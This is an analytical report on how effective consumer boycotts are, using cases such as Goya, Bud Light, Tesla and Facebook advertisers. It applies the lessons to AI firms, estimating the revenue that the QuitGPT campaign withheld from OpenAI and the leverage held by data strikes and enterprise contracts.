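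Li, Alarcon and colleagues (2018), in *Out of Site*, saw something similar among committed activists. They built a browser extension that hid or flagged boycotted companies in search results, and first tested it with 42 people from two boycott communities. Some participants exempted Amazon, even though they had installed the extension to help them boycott companies. Li and colleagues also note that boycotters usually can't see how many others have joined. Showing them the total can encourage them, but an early total may be so low that it discourages people.

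### Goya and French wine

In July 2020 Robert Unanue, chief executive of the Latin American food company Goya, praised President Trump at the White House. Opponents called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters organised a buycott. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2022), in *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism*, measured the result with household purchase records. Posts about the boycott far outnumbered posts about the buycott, yet Goya's sales rose by 22%. The increase disappeared within three weeks.

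Goya's sales rose by 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, where many people were buying the brand for the first time, but these customers didn't stay. According to INFORMS's *How Much Impact Do Boycotts and Buycotts Actually Have on Brand Sales?*, the buycott in heavily Democratic counties gave way to a modest boycott effect that lasted up to eight weeks. Latino households, Goya's core customers, hardly changed what they bought, perhaps because they were loyal to the brand or couldn't find a good substitute. The boycott could also reduce sales only so much, because few American households bought Goya regularly, as Food Dive noted, while anybody could buy a can of beans to support Trump.

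Bronnenberg and Dubé (2023), in *Comment on "Frontiers"*, cautioned against generalising from this case. Trump and his daughter Ivanka had posed with Goya products, which may have worked as celebrity advertising. Unanue had also announced a large food donation, which could have raised sales and hidden part of the boycott's effect. They add that sales may be the wrong measure, since activists wanted the board to discipline Unanue, and it censured him less than six months later. The censure is weak evidence that the boycott worked, however, because it came after Unanue publicly questioned the result of the 2020 election.

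The American boycott of French wine in 2003, over France's opposition to the Iraq war, shows that even a simple fall in sales can be hard to interpret. Larry Chavis and Phillip Leslie estimated that the boycott cut sales by 26% at its peak and by 13% on average, according to Institutional Investor's *Consumer Boycotts Work*. Orley Ashenfelter and colleagues later disputed that it had any effect, arguing that French wine was already losing popularity and always sells less after the winter holidays, when the boycott began. In Chavis and Leslie's figures, sales of mid-priced bottles fell least, and Leslie suggested in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Would Boycotting BP Do Any Good?* that people who buy them are more attached to their favourites.

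### Bud Light and Tesla

The Bud Light boycott did lasting damage. In April 2023 the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney promoted the beer on Instagram, and conservatives stopped buying it. Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu (2024) found that its sales over the next three months were about 28% lower than in the same months of earlier years. Sales didn't recover that year, and Modelo Especial overtook it as America's best-selling beer. Anheuser-Busch InBev, which owns Bud Light, reported that its US revenue fell 10.5% in the second quarter and 13.5% in the third.

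The company put two marketing executives on leave and shifted its advertising to sport and country music. It never fully apologized to the boycotters, but it also failed to defend Mulvaney, which angered gay and transgender customers. So it had no group of supporters ready to buy more beer in response to the boycott.

Tesla may have lost much more, though the size of the loss is disputed. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) estimated how many sales Tesla lost because of chief executive Elon Musk's politics. They compared monthly vehicle registrations in Democratic and Republican counties before and after October 2022, when Musk bought Twitter. Tesla sales in Democratic counties had been rising before then, so they assumed that this trend would have continued and measured how far sales fell short of it. As a check, they also compared Teslas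 with other electric and hybrid vehicles in the same counties.

Both methods gave similar results. Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million US sales by April 2025, and would otherwise have sold 67% to 83% more cars. Rival makers of electric and hybrid vehicles sold 17% to 22% more than they otherwise would have.

Industry analysts doubted the estimate, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla's best year in the United States was 2023, when it sold about 671,000 cars. The estimate implies that it would have averaged at least a million a year without Musk's politics. Kenneth Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced that many. Still, that is a lot to infer from a sales trend that might have levelled off anyway. The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. In NBC polls, the share of Democrats with a negative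 view of Musk rose from 28% in 2021 to 92% in March 2025, and Democrats had been Tesla's best customers.

Most of these people no longer wanted a Tesla and were not following an organised campaign with a demand. Musk said in April 2025 that he would spend less time working for the Trump administration, but his appointment was temporary, so lost sales may not have been the reason.

### Cottage cheese in Israel

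Israel's cottage cheese boycott achieved its narrower aim of lowering the price. The price had risen steeply after the government lifted price controls in 2006. In June 2011 a Facebook group urged people to stop buying cottage cheese, and the average price soon fell from about 7 shekels a tub to about 5.5.

Igal Hendel, Saul Lach and Yossi Spiegel later estimated from supermarket data that demand at the start of the boycott would have been 30% higher without it. Shoppers also became more willing to switch brands over price, so a company that raised its price would lose more customers than before. Yet prices stayed lower than this change would explain and were still low six years later. The economists suggest that the producers feared another boycott, a public backlash or the return of price controls.

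This campaign had unusual advantages. Everyone could see the price on the shelf, the producers could cut it quickly, and participants only had to go without one kind of cheese. The government could also bring back price controls, which gave the producers a reason to settle.

### Why some losses last

A boycott causes lasting losses only if regular customers leave. Bud Light and Tesla offended many of their own customers, whereas many of Goya's loudest critics rarely bought its food. Regular customers also need an alternative. Bud Light drinkers could buy another light beer from the same shelf at a similar price, and by 2022 Tesla buyers had a growing choice of electric cars.

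It also helps a boycott if other people can see what someone buys. If a man orders a Bud Light in a bar where his friends are boycotting it, they will comment, and Tesla owners put stickers on their cars to distance themselves from Musk. By contrast, few people know which brand of beans their neighbours eat. Visibility can keep a boycott going after the anger has faded, because people are embarrassed to go back to the product.

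Buycotts matter most when the product is cheap. Republicans could support Goya for a couple of dollars, but few people will buy a car to make a political point. The share of Republicans with a positive view of Musk rose from 30% to 75% between 2021 and 2025, but Tesla still lost sales overall.

Repeated provocation is another difference. Unanue made a single remark, while Musk kept giving opponents new reasons to stay away for more than two years. Bud Light is an exception, since one promotion was enough to make drinkers switch to a nearly identical beer, and they then had little reason to switch back.

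### The advertisers who left Facebook

In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies stopped advertising on Facebook in a campaign called Stop Hate for Profit. Civil rights groups organised it to make the company do more about hate speech and misinformation. Unilever, Coca-Cola, Starbucks and other well-known companies paused their spending. Facebook's shares fell 8.3% on the day Unilever joined, but recovered within two weeks.

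The boycott barely affected Facebook's revenue. The company had more than eight million advertisers, most of them small businesses. Its 100 largest supplied only 16% of second-quarter revenue, and most of them didn't join. Pathmatics, an advertising data firm, estimated that the 100 biggest spenders spent 12% less in July than a year earlier, but the pandemic had also begun in between. Facebook's revenue rose by 22% in the third quarter. Mark Zuckerberg, who controlled most of the shareholder votes, had told employees that the advertisers would be back soon enough.

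Facebook did make some changes. It began labelling rule-breaking posts that it left up as newsworthy, extended its ban on hateful advertisements, and agreed to appoint a senior executive for civil rights. In October it banned Holocaust denial. The organisers said after meeting Zuckerberg in July that the company had not met most of their demands. Some of the changes also had other likely causes, including a civil rights audit begun two years earlier and the approaching presidential election. The boycott probably hastened a few of the changes, which fits King's view that publicity can bring concessions even when revenue holds up.

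### Applying the odds to AI subscriptions

One in four is a reasonable estimate of the chance that an AI firm will concede to a campaign that gets national coverage, names only that firm and asks for something cheap and easy to check. The odds should be much lower for a demand such as delaying a major model by several months, because that would cost far more than withdrawing an advertisement. No one has studied enough AI boycotts to give a separate rate for them.

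AI subscriptions make some parts of a boycott easier. A shopper has to refuse Bud Light on every trip to the supermarket, but a subscriber cancels once and stays out until they decide to return. Most casual users also have a close substitute, because several firms sell capable chatbots at similar prices. Sympathisers can join a buycott by subscribing to a rival, which costs about as much per month as a few beers. Supporters of the boycotted firm can subscribe to it just as cheaply, though, and offset some of the cancellations.

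Other features make it harder. Someone can cancel a subscription and keep using the free version, which reduces the firm's income but spares them most of the sacrifice. People mostly use chatbots in private, so friends are less likely to notice or object when a boycotter returns. Delacote's problem is also severe, because a programmer who uses an AI model all day may pay ten times as much as a casual subscriber but would have to rebuild how they work in order to leave.

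Bad publicity could still be expensive. If Anthropic's shares fell 0.46%, like those of the average target in King's study, a market value of $2 trillion would shrink by about $9 billion on paper, more than ten times what the company earned from subscriptions in 2025. But shareholders could not force Anthropic's founders to concede, just as Facebook's could not force Zuckerberg. Anthropic and OpenAI are also in the news every day, so a few articles about a boycott like QuitGPT will stand out much less than they would have for Toyota in 2001.

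## Estimating how much revenue consumers can withhold

QuitGPT, the best-known consumer boycott of an AI firm so far, probably cost OpenAI well under 1% of a year's revenue. Its organisers have claimed as many as 4.5 million participants, but they estimate that the campaign led only about 200,000 people to cancel a subscription. Estimating lost revenue from a participant count requires knowing how many participants were paying, how much they paid, and how long they stayed away.

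### QuitGPT from January to autumn 2026

The campaign began in January over Greg Brockman's donation to the pro-Trump fund and ICE's use of OpenAI's technology. The organisers describe themselves as democracy activists, and some are anonymous. They said their first Instagram post drew 20 million views in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information safely. The actor Mark Ruffalo then shared the campaign with his followers.

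In February QuitGPT promised on its website to stop pushing the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to ending all donations to Trump, the Republicans and the industry's political fund. The campaign grew much faster at the end of that month. On 27 February, hours after Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon broke down, OpenAI announced that it would supply its models to the military's classified networks. A Reddit post titled "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" got 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*. The organisers later added a second demand, that OpenAI refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons.

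Few people protested in person. About three dozen gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March, according to Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, and several of them had nothing to cancel because they already used Claude. By June the campaign had shifted its focus to OpenAI's plans to sell shares, according to Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026). LaPresse's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026) reported that dozens of activists marched outside the company's developer conference at the end of September and called on it to cut ties with the Trump administration. ChatGPT meanwhile kept growing. In November OpenAI reported 100 million paying customers, about twice as many as outsiders had estimated in March.

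### What the organisers counted

In February the website claimed 700,000 people had committed to the boycott, while the organisers said tens of thousands had signed up to quit their subscriptions, according to Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral*. The website's total had reached 1.2 million shortly before the Pentagon deal, according to a commenter on *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*. Farrant's *'Cancel ChatGPT'* put the total at 1.5 million by about 2 March, and it reached 2.5 million within days, according to KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026). In the spring the organisers claimed 4.5 million.

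These people had "taken action", which a footnote on the website defined as sharing the campaign on social media or joining on the site. Someone who has never used ChatGPT can do either, as can a subscriber who keeps paying, and a person who does both might count twice. Someone who cancels quietly isn't counted at all. The totals therefore measure publicity rather than lost revenue, though King's studies suggest that publicity may be what moves managers.

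The total in June was four million, half a million lower than in the spring. According to Caswell, the organisers were by then also using app usage data, so they may have changed their method. Usage data can identify people who actually left, but it can't distinguish a boycotter from someone who lost interest in ChatGPT or preferred Gemini.

The introduction to *Raving Against the Machine* says that the campaign mobilised over four million people to cancel subscriptions, but the paper later gives the organisers' own estimate of the cancellations they caused as just over 200,000, about one for every 22 people they counted as participants. The organisers didn't explain how they arrived at this estimate, and Psst.org didn't verify it, but it is the best starting point available. It is probably closer to an upper bound than a lower bound on the cancellations they caused directly, because organisers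 have little reason to understate their own success.

The organisers also said the cancellations had cut OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion. OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so nobody observed such a fall. At $20 a month, 200,000 subscribers pay $48 million a year, and $1.5 billion is about 31 times that. The organisers may have multiplied the lost revenue by the ratio of OpenAI's valuation to its sales, which would assume that investors expect those customers never to return.

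### What the uninstall figures show

The most widely repeated statistic about the boycott comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how people use apps. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports the firm's estimate that US uninstalls of the ChatGPT app nearly quadrupled, rising 295%, between Friday 27 and Saturday 28 February.

Lee gives no absolute number, so the Saturday total could be 79,000 if 20,000 Americans removed the app on the Friday, or 790,000 if 200,000 did. The comparison also depends heavily on whether that Friday was typical.

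A large percentage increase can come from a small base. One-star reviews rose by 775% on the Saturday, doubled on the Sunday and rose by another 480% on the Monday, when there were just over 5,000. Those increases imply that there were only about 50 on the Friday.

A longer comparison is more informative. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that US uninstalls peaked in the week of 9 to 15 March at roughly 200% above the app's average. That is three times the usual rate, or about two extra weeks' worth of ordinary uninstalls, so the reaction lasted well beyond a single weekend. *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026) reports that uninstalls later fell back closer to the average.

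A subscriber who deletes the ChatGPT app from a phone keeps paying until they cancel separately, and can still use the website. People who leave a service in anger often don't take all the steps needed to leave it. A study of former users of the dating app Grindr found that only a minority of those who deleted the app tried to close their account or remove their data.

Other measures from the same days show a milder reaction. US downloads of ChatGPT fell 13% on the Saturday but had risen 14% on the Friday, so they were back at about Thursday's level. The number of Americans using the app fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, yet it was only 2% lower than at the start of the week. Visits to the website were down 17%, but Lee compares a Sunday with a Monday, when more people are at work. Worldwide, daily users rose 3% on the following Monday.

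The evidence that people moved to Claude is stronger. Claude reached the top of Apple's US app chart on 28 February, and on 2 March its US downloads exceeded ChatGPT's for the first time. Revenue from subscriptions bought inside the Claude app rose 28% one day and 25% the next, or 60% in all, so some of the newcomers were clearly willing to pay. But Claude's mobile audience had been only about one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's, so it could grow rapidly without ChatGPT losing a noticeable share of its users.

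### From participants to lost revenue

The revenue a boycott withholds can be estimated by multiplying the number of people who leave by the share who were paying, the monthly price and the number of months they stay away. Dividing the result by the company's annual revenue gives the proportion withheld.

Alberto Romero (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, tried this in the first week of March with a scenario that he chose to be drastic:

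1. Ten million people leave.
2. At 5% paying, that is 500,000 subscribers.
3. At $20 a month each, OpenAI loses $10 million a month.
4. Over a year it loses $120 million.
5. OpenAI was aiming for about $30 billion of revenue in 2026, so the loss is 0.4%.

Romero's own answer was 0.33%, which corresponds to ten months of lost payments instead of twelve. Either way, the loss from a boycott of this size is negligible for OpenAI.

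OpenAI's revenue has since risen to about $40 billion a year, so the same loss is now only 0.3% of revenue. But the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who pay has also risen, to 8.5%, so if ten million users left, 850,000 of them would be subscribers. The table uses the newer revenue figure and a price of $20 throughout.

| Scenario | Subscribers who leave | Months away | Revenue lost | Share of $40bn |
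|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' estimate, with a return after three months | 200,000 | 3 | $12m | 0.03% |
| Organisers' estimate, for a full year | 200,000 | 12 | $48m | 0.12% |
| Ten million leavers, 5% paying | 500,000 | 12 | $120m | 0.3% |
| Ten million leavers, 8.5% paying | 850,000 | 12 | $204m | 0.5% |
| Four million subscribers cancel | 4,000,000 | 12 | $960m | 2.4% |

The last row is based on the claim, taken literally, that over four million people cancelled. That would have been about one in twelve of ChatGPT's subscribers in March, and OpenAI would almost certainly have noticed.

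The price each subscriber pays matters less than the number who leave, unless the boycott attracts heavy users. If one leaver in ten had been on the $200-a-month plan, the average would be $38 and every loss in the table would nearly double. But OpenAI's paying customers probably pay less than $20 a month on average. Consumers supply somewhat under half of its revenue, or at most $20 billion a year, which is no more than $17 a month for each of its 100 million paying customers.

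The table also treats every cancellation as a loss caused by the boycott, although some of these people would have cancelled anyway. The loss of profit is smaller than the loss of revenue because OpenAI no longer pays for the computing power these customers used.

OpenAI was also growing so fast that new customers quickly replaced the ones who left. Its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) rose from $21.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $25 billion at the end of February, according to Platformer, an increase of about $61 million a day. The $48 million a year that 200,000 subscribers had been paying is less than one day's growth.

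OpenAI went back to the Pentagon in early March to seek further safeguards in the contract. The revenue it had lost from cancelled subscriptions by then was too small to explain that decision, but its executives couldn't know in the first week how far the boycott would spread, and they may have acted because they feared larger losses.

### How many subscribers would have to leave

An organiser can also start with a target loss and calculate how many boycotters it would take. To cost OpenAI 5% of its annual revenue, or $2 billion, a boycott would have to persuade 8.3 million subscribers, again about one in twelve, to give up their subscriptions for a year. If boycotters are as likely to be paying as other users, 98 million people would have to take part, and QuitGPT has never claimed more than a twentieth of that number.

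Romero thought that OpenAI would have to lose 500,000 subscribers every month for a year before anyone mentioned it in discussing the company's quarterly results. OpenAI would lose twelve monthly payments from each subscriber in the first group, eleven from each in the second, and so on, for a total of $780 million, or about 2% of current revenue. By December six million people would have left, and OpenAI would enter the next year with $1.4 billion less in annual subscriptions. A slow boycott that keeps recruiting therefore costs OpenAI much more than its first few months suggest.

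He also considered a much higher threshold. In experiments by the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues, groups of about 20 people settled on a shared convention, and a committed minority then tried to change it. The minority failed when it made up less than 25% of the group and succeeded at 25%. A quarter of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users at the time would have been 225 million people. Romero acknowledged that the experiment concerned social norms in small groups, and that people might abandon a product more readily. The comparison is weaker than he acknowledged, because the participants were trying to coordinate, whereas someone who uses Claude loses almost nothing if their friends still use ChatGPT. A boycott can also win a concession without destroying the product.

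Cancelling individual subscriptions is a laborious way to withhold a given sum. The organisers described a supporter at the University of Edinburgh who collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth over $1 million a year, about as much as 4,200 individual subscriptions. The university might ignore the petition, but if it agreed, OpenAI would lose about eight times as much revenue as it would if those 500 people each cancelled a subscription.

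### Whether the boycott cost ChatGPT its majority

ChatGPT's share of the worldwide audience for AI assistants fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026, just after the boycott took off. By the end of May it was 46.4%, compared with 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude, according to *ChatGPT's market share slips below 50% for first time* (Mehta, 2026). Campaigners could easily credit the boycott for this decline.

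ChatGPT wasn't shrinking, however. It had more than 1.1 billion monthly users, and in May its app had become the fastest ever to reach a billion. Gemini had 662 million users and Claude 245 million. These figures match the percentages only if the total is about 2.4 billion, which suggests that Sensor Tower added up the users of every assistant and counted people once for each assistant they use. If so, ChatGPT's share can fall even if nobody leaves, because anyone who keeps ChatGPT and also starts using Gemini adds to the total. Romero reported that one chatbot user in five had more than one chatbot app installed, up from one in twenty at the end of 2023.

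QuitGPT claims 4.5 million participants, which is too few to explain the fall in ChatGPT's share. If all of them had used ChatGPT and moved to a rival, ChatGPT's share would have dropped by about 0.2 percentage points. It dropped by at least 3.6 points between when it was above 50% and the end of May.

The decline also began long before the campaign. ChatGPT's share of the US mobile app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. (This measure differs from the worldwide one, so the two can't be joined into a single series.) In December 2025, visits to Gemini's website rose by 28% while visits to ChatGPT's fell by nearly 6%, according to Fortune (2026).

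Google could put Gemini on Android phones and inside services that people already used, an advantage that didn't depend on any boycott. Claude was earning a reputation as a good tool for work, and had made it easier for new users to import what another chatbot remembered about them. Rivals also offered free versions, so trying one cost nothing. OpenAI began testing ads in February and by May was showing them to 17% of daily users, which made its free service somewhat less attractive. QuitGPT listed advertising among its complaints, so a person who left over the ads might have called that a boycott.

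The Pentagon dispute probably contributed to Claude's US growth. Sensor Tower found that many people who removed ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude, whose US share rose from 4.4% to nearly 14% in the year to May. But Claude had already climbed about 100 places on Apple's US chart between 28 January, when it ranked 124th, and 22 February, several days before the deal. Some later users must also have come to reward Anthropic for its refusal, or because they first heard of Claude in the news, without joining QuitGPT.

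The dispute seems to have sped up a shift already under way in the United States, and the boycott seems to have had little to do with ChatGPT losing its majority worldwide.

### What free users can withhold

OpenAI saves money on computing when free users leave, but it also loses some benefits that they bring.

Advertising losses are the easiest to estimate. OpenAI earns roughly a dollar a year in advertising from each free user, so losing ten million of them would cost it about $10 million, or 0.025% of revenue. That loss could grow as OpenAI shows more advertisements to more people. Online advertising businesses such as Facebook make nearly all their money from people who pay nothing, and if ChatGPT came to rely on advertising in the same way, its free users would gain leverage.

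Some free users would also have subscribed later. If one in fifty would have done so within the year and paid for six months on average, ten million departures would cost another $24 million, more than the lost advertising.

OpenAI may care most about its growth figures, since it plans to sell shares and regularly reports ChatGPT's weekly users to investors. ChatGPT grew from 900 million weekly users in February to nearly 1.2 billion in November, gaining about 30 million a month. At that rate, losing ten million users would undo only about ten days of growth. The same loss would be much more damaging if growth had nearly stalled, because it could turn a small increase into a decline just as investors were deciding what the company was worth.

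### Data strikes

Free users also supply data. *Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) argues that the public has power over technology companies because their products depend on data that people generate. It describes three ways to use this power. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they supply misleading data to make a system perform worse, though this may be illegal and can harm other users. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor.

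A data strike requires less of participants than an ordinary boycott because they can keep using the service. An Amazon customer can keep shopping but stop writing reviews. A ChatGPT user can turn off the setting that lets OpenAI train on their conversations and keep using the chatbot as before. QuitGPT could ask people who would never give up ChatGPT to turn off that setting instead.

Each extra piece of data improves a system less than the one before, so a company can easily spare the data it loses in a small strike. Suppose that a model's error rate falls with the tenth root of the amount of data, so halving the errors takes about a thousand times as much data. If 4.5 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users withheld their conversations, and all users had been supplying the same amount, OpenAI would lose 0.4% of this data. The model's error rate would rise by 0.04%, which no customer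 would notice. Even if half of all users took part, it would rise by only about 7%.

A small competitor has much more to gain. Under the same assumption, if a company with one million users attracted those 4.5 million people, it would have five and a half times as much data and could cut its error rate by about 16%. Vincent and colleagues therefore think a small group can achieve more by contributing data than by withholding it. They add that a better product may not be enough, because a new company also needs capital and its customers must take the trouble to switch.

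Another problem is that a boycott may give competitors little useful data. QuitGPT recommends Confer, Alpine and Lumo as more private or open-source alternatives. A service that protects privacy by not training on its users' conversations gains customers from the boycott, but little or no data. People who move to Gemini or Claude may help improve those models, but Google and Anthropic already have plenty of data.

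The theory also fits chatbots less well than the recommendation systems that Vincent and colleagues used for many of their examples. A film service learns what to recommend largely from its own customers' ratings. A language model does most of its learning from books, websites and code before any customer uses it, and labs increasingly train on material that other models generate or on tasks that computers can grade. Publishers who block AI companies from copying their websites probably withhold something more valuable than the conversations of a few million users.

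Conversations are more useful for teaching a model how to behave and for finding where it fails. OpenAI, for instance, used feedback on GPT-4o to shape the personality of later models. A strike could matter more if it involved people whose conversations are hard to replace, such as speakers of rare languages or experts working on difficult problems. Vincent and colleagues make a similar point about recruiting particularly valuable participants.

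Deleting old conversations achieves less than many people expect. When users were leaving in March, technology analysts advised them to save their chats and then delete the history. That may protect their privacy, but it doesn't remove what a model has already learned from the chats. A deletion strike works only if the company retrains its models without the data or has to discard them. The US Federal Trade Commission set a precedent in 2021 when it made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them. But that was an order from a regulator, and retraining a frontier model would cost far more.

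Many of the experts whose conversations would be most valuable to OpenAI use ChatGPT through an employer. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data by default, so these experts usually have no training data to withhold, but their employers can still decline to sign or renew a contract.

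## Assessing customers tied in by enterprise contracts

An office worker who objects to her employer's AI supplier has no subscription to cancel. Her employer holds the contract and pays for her licence whether or not she uses it, so if she stops, the supplier loses no revenue and saves the cost of answering her questions. To withhold any revenue, she first has to persuade whoever buys the software, who also has to consider price, security and the work of replacing it.

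Sometimes even the buyer has no contract with the lab. A hospital might use a records system that sends doctors' notes to Claude for summarising. The hospital pays the system's vendor, so it can't drop Claude without replacing the system or persuading the vendor to change models.

In other cases the seller is a cloud company, which keeps part of the money. Reuters calculated that the cloud companies that resell Claude kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025. Hindustan Times reported that the fees Anthropic pays to all its sales partners rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026. That would be about 35 cents per dollar of cloud sales if the cloud companies received all of it. When a customer withholds a dollar from one of these sellers, Anthropic therefore loses noticeably less than a dollar.

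Buying through a cloud company can also make it easier for a customer to leave an AI lab. Large firms often commit to spending a certain amount with Amazon or Microsoft over several years, and each of these companies sells models from more than one lab. A firm can switch from Claude to another lab's model in the same catalogue and still meet that commitment.

### The terms that hold a customer

Suppliers' standard terms differ most on whether a customer can leave early. Under the business terms OpenAI published in late 2023, a customer could end a fixed-period subscription early only for a few reasons, such as a serious breach that OpenAI failed to correct within 30 days. Disapproving of OpenAI's conduct was not one of them, and OpenAI generally gave no refunds. The subscription renewed automatically unless one side gave notice at least 30 days before the period ended. Microsoft lets a customer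 cancel an annual licence for software such as its Copilot assistant during the first seven days, after which the customer owes the full year's fee.

Anthropic's standard terms for developers and businesses are much looser. A customer can end the agreement at any time by giving notice, while Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. But big buyers negotiate their own contracts, which override the standard terms.

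Many of the negotiated contracts include a minimum spend. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has been moving large customers to multi-year deals that they can't cancel, with a fixed minimum in exchange for cheaper tokens. A customer that has promised $1 million a year and normally spends $1.5 million can withhold only $500,000 a year until the deal ends.

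Contracts and published policies also set how much notice customers get before a provider retires a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for models it has released publicly, and Amazon promises at least six months for models in its Bedrock catalogue. Retirement dates are useful to anyone who wants a company to change supplier, because the company has to test a replacement anyway and trying a rival's model at the same time adds relatively little work.

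### How quickly business customers can leave

Most of Anthropic's revenue does not come from long commitments. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn reports. In June 2026, customers had committed to about $10.8 billion of future purchases. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was $11.56 billion, so these commitments covered less than three months of sales at that rate. Accounting rules allow companies to exclude contracts of a year or less, so the $10.8 billion figure may make customers look freer to leave than they are.

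Some customers can switch models within minutes, sometimes by changing one setting, because they send their requests through a gateway, a service that passes each request to the model the customer has chosen. On the gateway run by Vercel, a company that hosts software for developers, open models (which anyone can download and run) rose from 13% of text traffic in April 2026 to more than half in August, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Yet Anthropic kept nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers seem to have moved simple, high-volume work to cheap models while continuing to pay for Claude on harder tasks. Other businesses probably switch more slowly, since Vercel's customers had already chosen a service built for switching.

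Surveys suggest that companies often use several suppliers but seldom drop one. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025 and found that 37% were using five or more models, up from 29% the year before. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 150 technical leaders in mid-2025. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous twelve months, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. A company with several suppliers can still punish one without ending a contract, by giving it a smaller share of the work.

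Customers find it harder to leave once a model has become part of how their staff work. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), a report for investors, argues that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is so deeply built into the systems customers use to test and release software that swapping the model would not dislodge it. PitchBook estimates that a lead on benchmarks lasts six to twelve months, but switching remains difficult after that.

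Zapier, which sells software for connecting other programs, polled 500 US executives, and 47% said their company would stop functioning properly if its main AI supplier shut off the service the next day. A company that boycotts its supplier can choose the date and prepare, so the poll exaggerates the difficulty of leaving on purpose. Anthropic's sudden withdrawal of two models in June was a better test. Jan Karstens, technology chief at the software firm Avantra, said in ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* that teams that had planned for any model to vanish "barely noticed", while everyone else had to scramble.

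A few customers are large enough to matter on their own. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that five customers supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, though none exceeds 10% of the total. They paid Anthropic roughly $1.7 billion each on average in the first nine months of 2026. At that rate, one of them pays about $48 million every eight days, as much as OpenAI would lose in a year from all the cancellations that QuitGPT's organisers credit to their campaign. Another 245 or so customers spend at least $10 million a year.

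These companies can also apply pressure by refusing to increase their spending. For every $100 that customers spent with Anthropic a year earlier, the same group, including those who left, was spending about $900 by September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. A customer that kept its spending at $100 would not break its contract or need to find a replacement for Anthropic's products, but it would deny Anthropic $800 of the growth that investors are paying for. However, Anthropic might never learn the reason unless the customer explained it.

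### A 1,000-seat customer that objects in March

Suppose a company buys 1,000 seats for one year, starting 1 January, at $30 per seat per month, the price Microsoft charged when it launched Copilot for its office software. The contract is worth $360,000, gives the company no right to cancel, and renews automatically unless the company gives 30 days' notice. At the start of March the supplier drops a safety commitment, and the company objects.

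The company owes the remaining $300,000 even if all 1,000 people stop using the product that day, so the supplier loses no revenue until the following January. If the company doesn't give notice by the beginning of December, it owes another $360,000, and its objection can't reduce the supplier's revenue until 22 months after it complained.

The company could move to a rival at once or wait for the contract to end. The costs below are invented for a case in which the rival charges the same price.

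| Cost to the customer | Leave in March | Leave at renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Two hours' training for 1,000 people at $50 an hour | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Two engineers for three months to reconnect other software | $90,000 | $90,000 |
| Security and legal review of the rival | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Paying two suppliers at once | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Total | $530,000 | $260,000 |

Leaving in March costs the company an extra $270,000 and takes no additional revenue from the supplier. The company may still want to leave at once on principle, or because it no longer trusts the product. If it wants leverage, it would do better to spend $15,000 on fifty trial seats with the rival from March to December, which would prepare it to switch and show the supplier that its threat to leave is real.

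When the two sides meet in the autumn, the supplier knows that leaving will cost its customer $260,000, so it may suspect a bluff. But the supplier would lose $360,000 a year in revenue, or $216,000 in profit if serving the customer takes 40% of that revenue. It should be willing to make an inexpensive concession to keep the contract. The customer could ask to see the results of outside safety tests, or to commit for six months instead of twelve.

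Its most useful demand is probably the right to leave without penalty if the supplier weakens a named safety commitment. The supplier gives up nothing by agreeing to this as long as it keeps that commitment. With such a clause and 30 days' notice, the same objection in March would have reduced revenue from April.

The company has almost no chance of getting OpenAI to delay a model for everyone. Its $360,000 is about 0.0009% of OpenAI's annual revenue, and a hundred companies like it would together supply less than 0.1%.

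If the company had paid by use, with no minimum, it could have moved its $30,000 of monthly work elsewhere in March and reduced the supplier's revenue that month.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest case of a large buyer using its business to change a safety policy is a government that wanted the policy loosened. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, and Claude was soon running on classified military systems. The US reportedly used it in the January 2026 operation that captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

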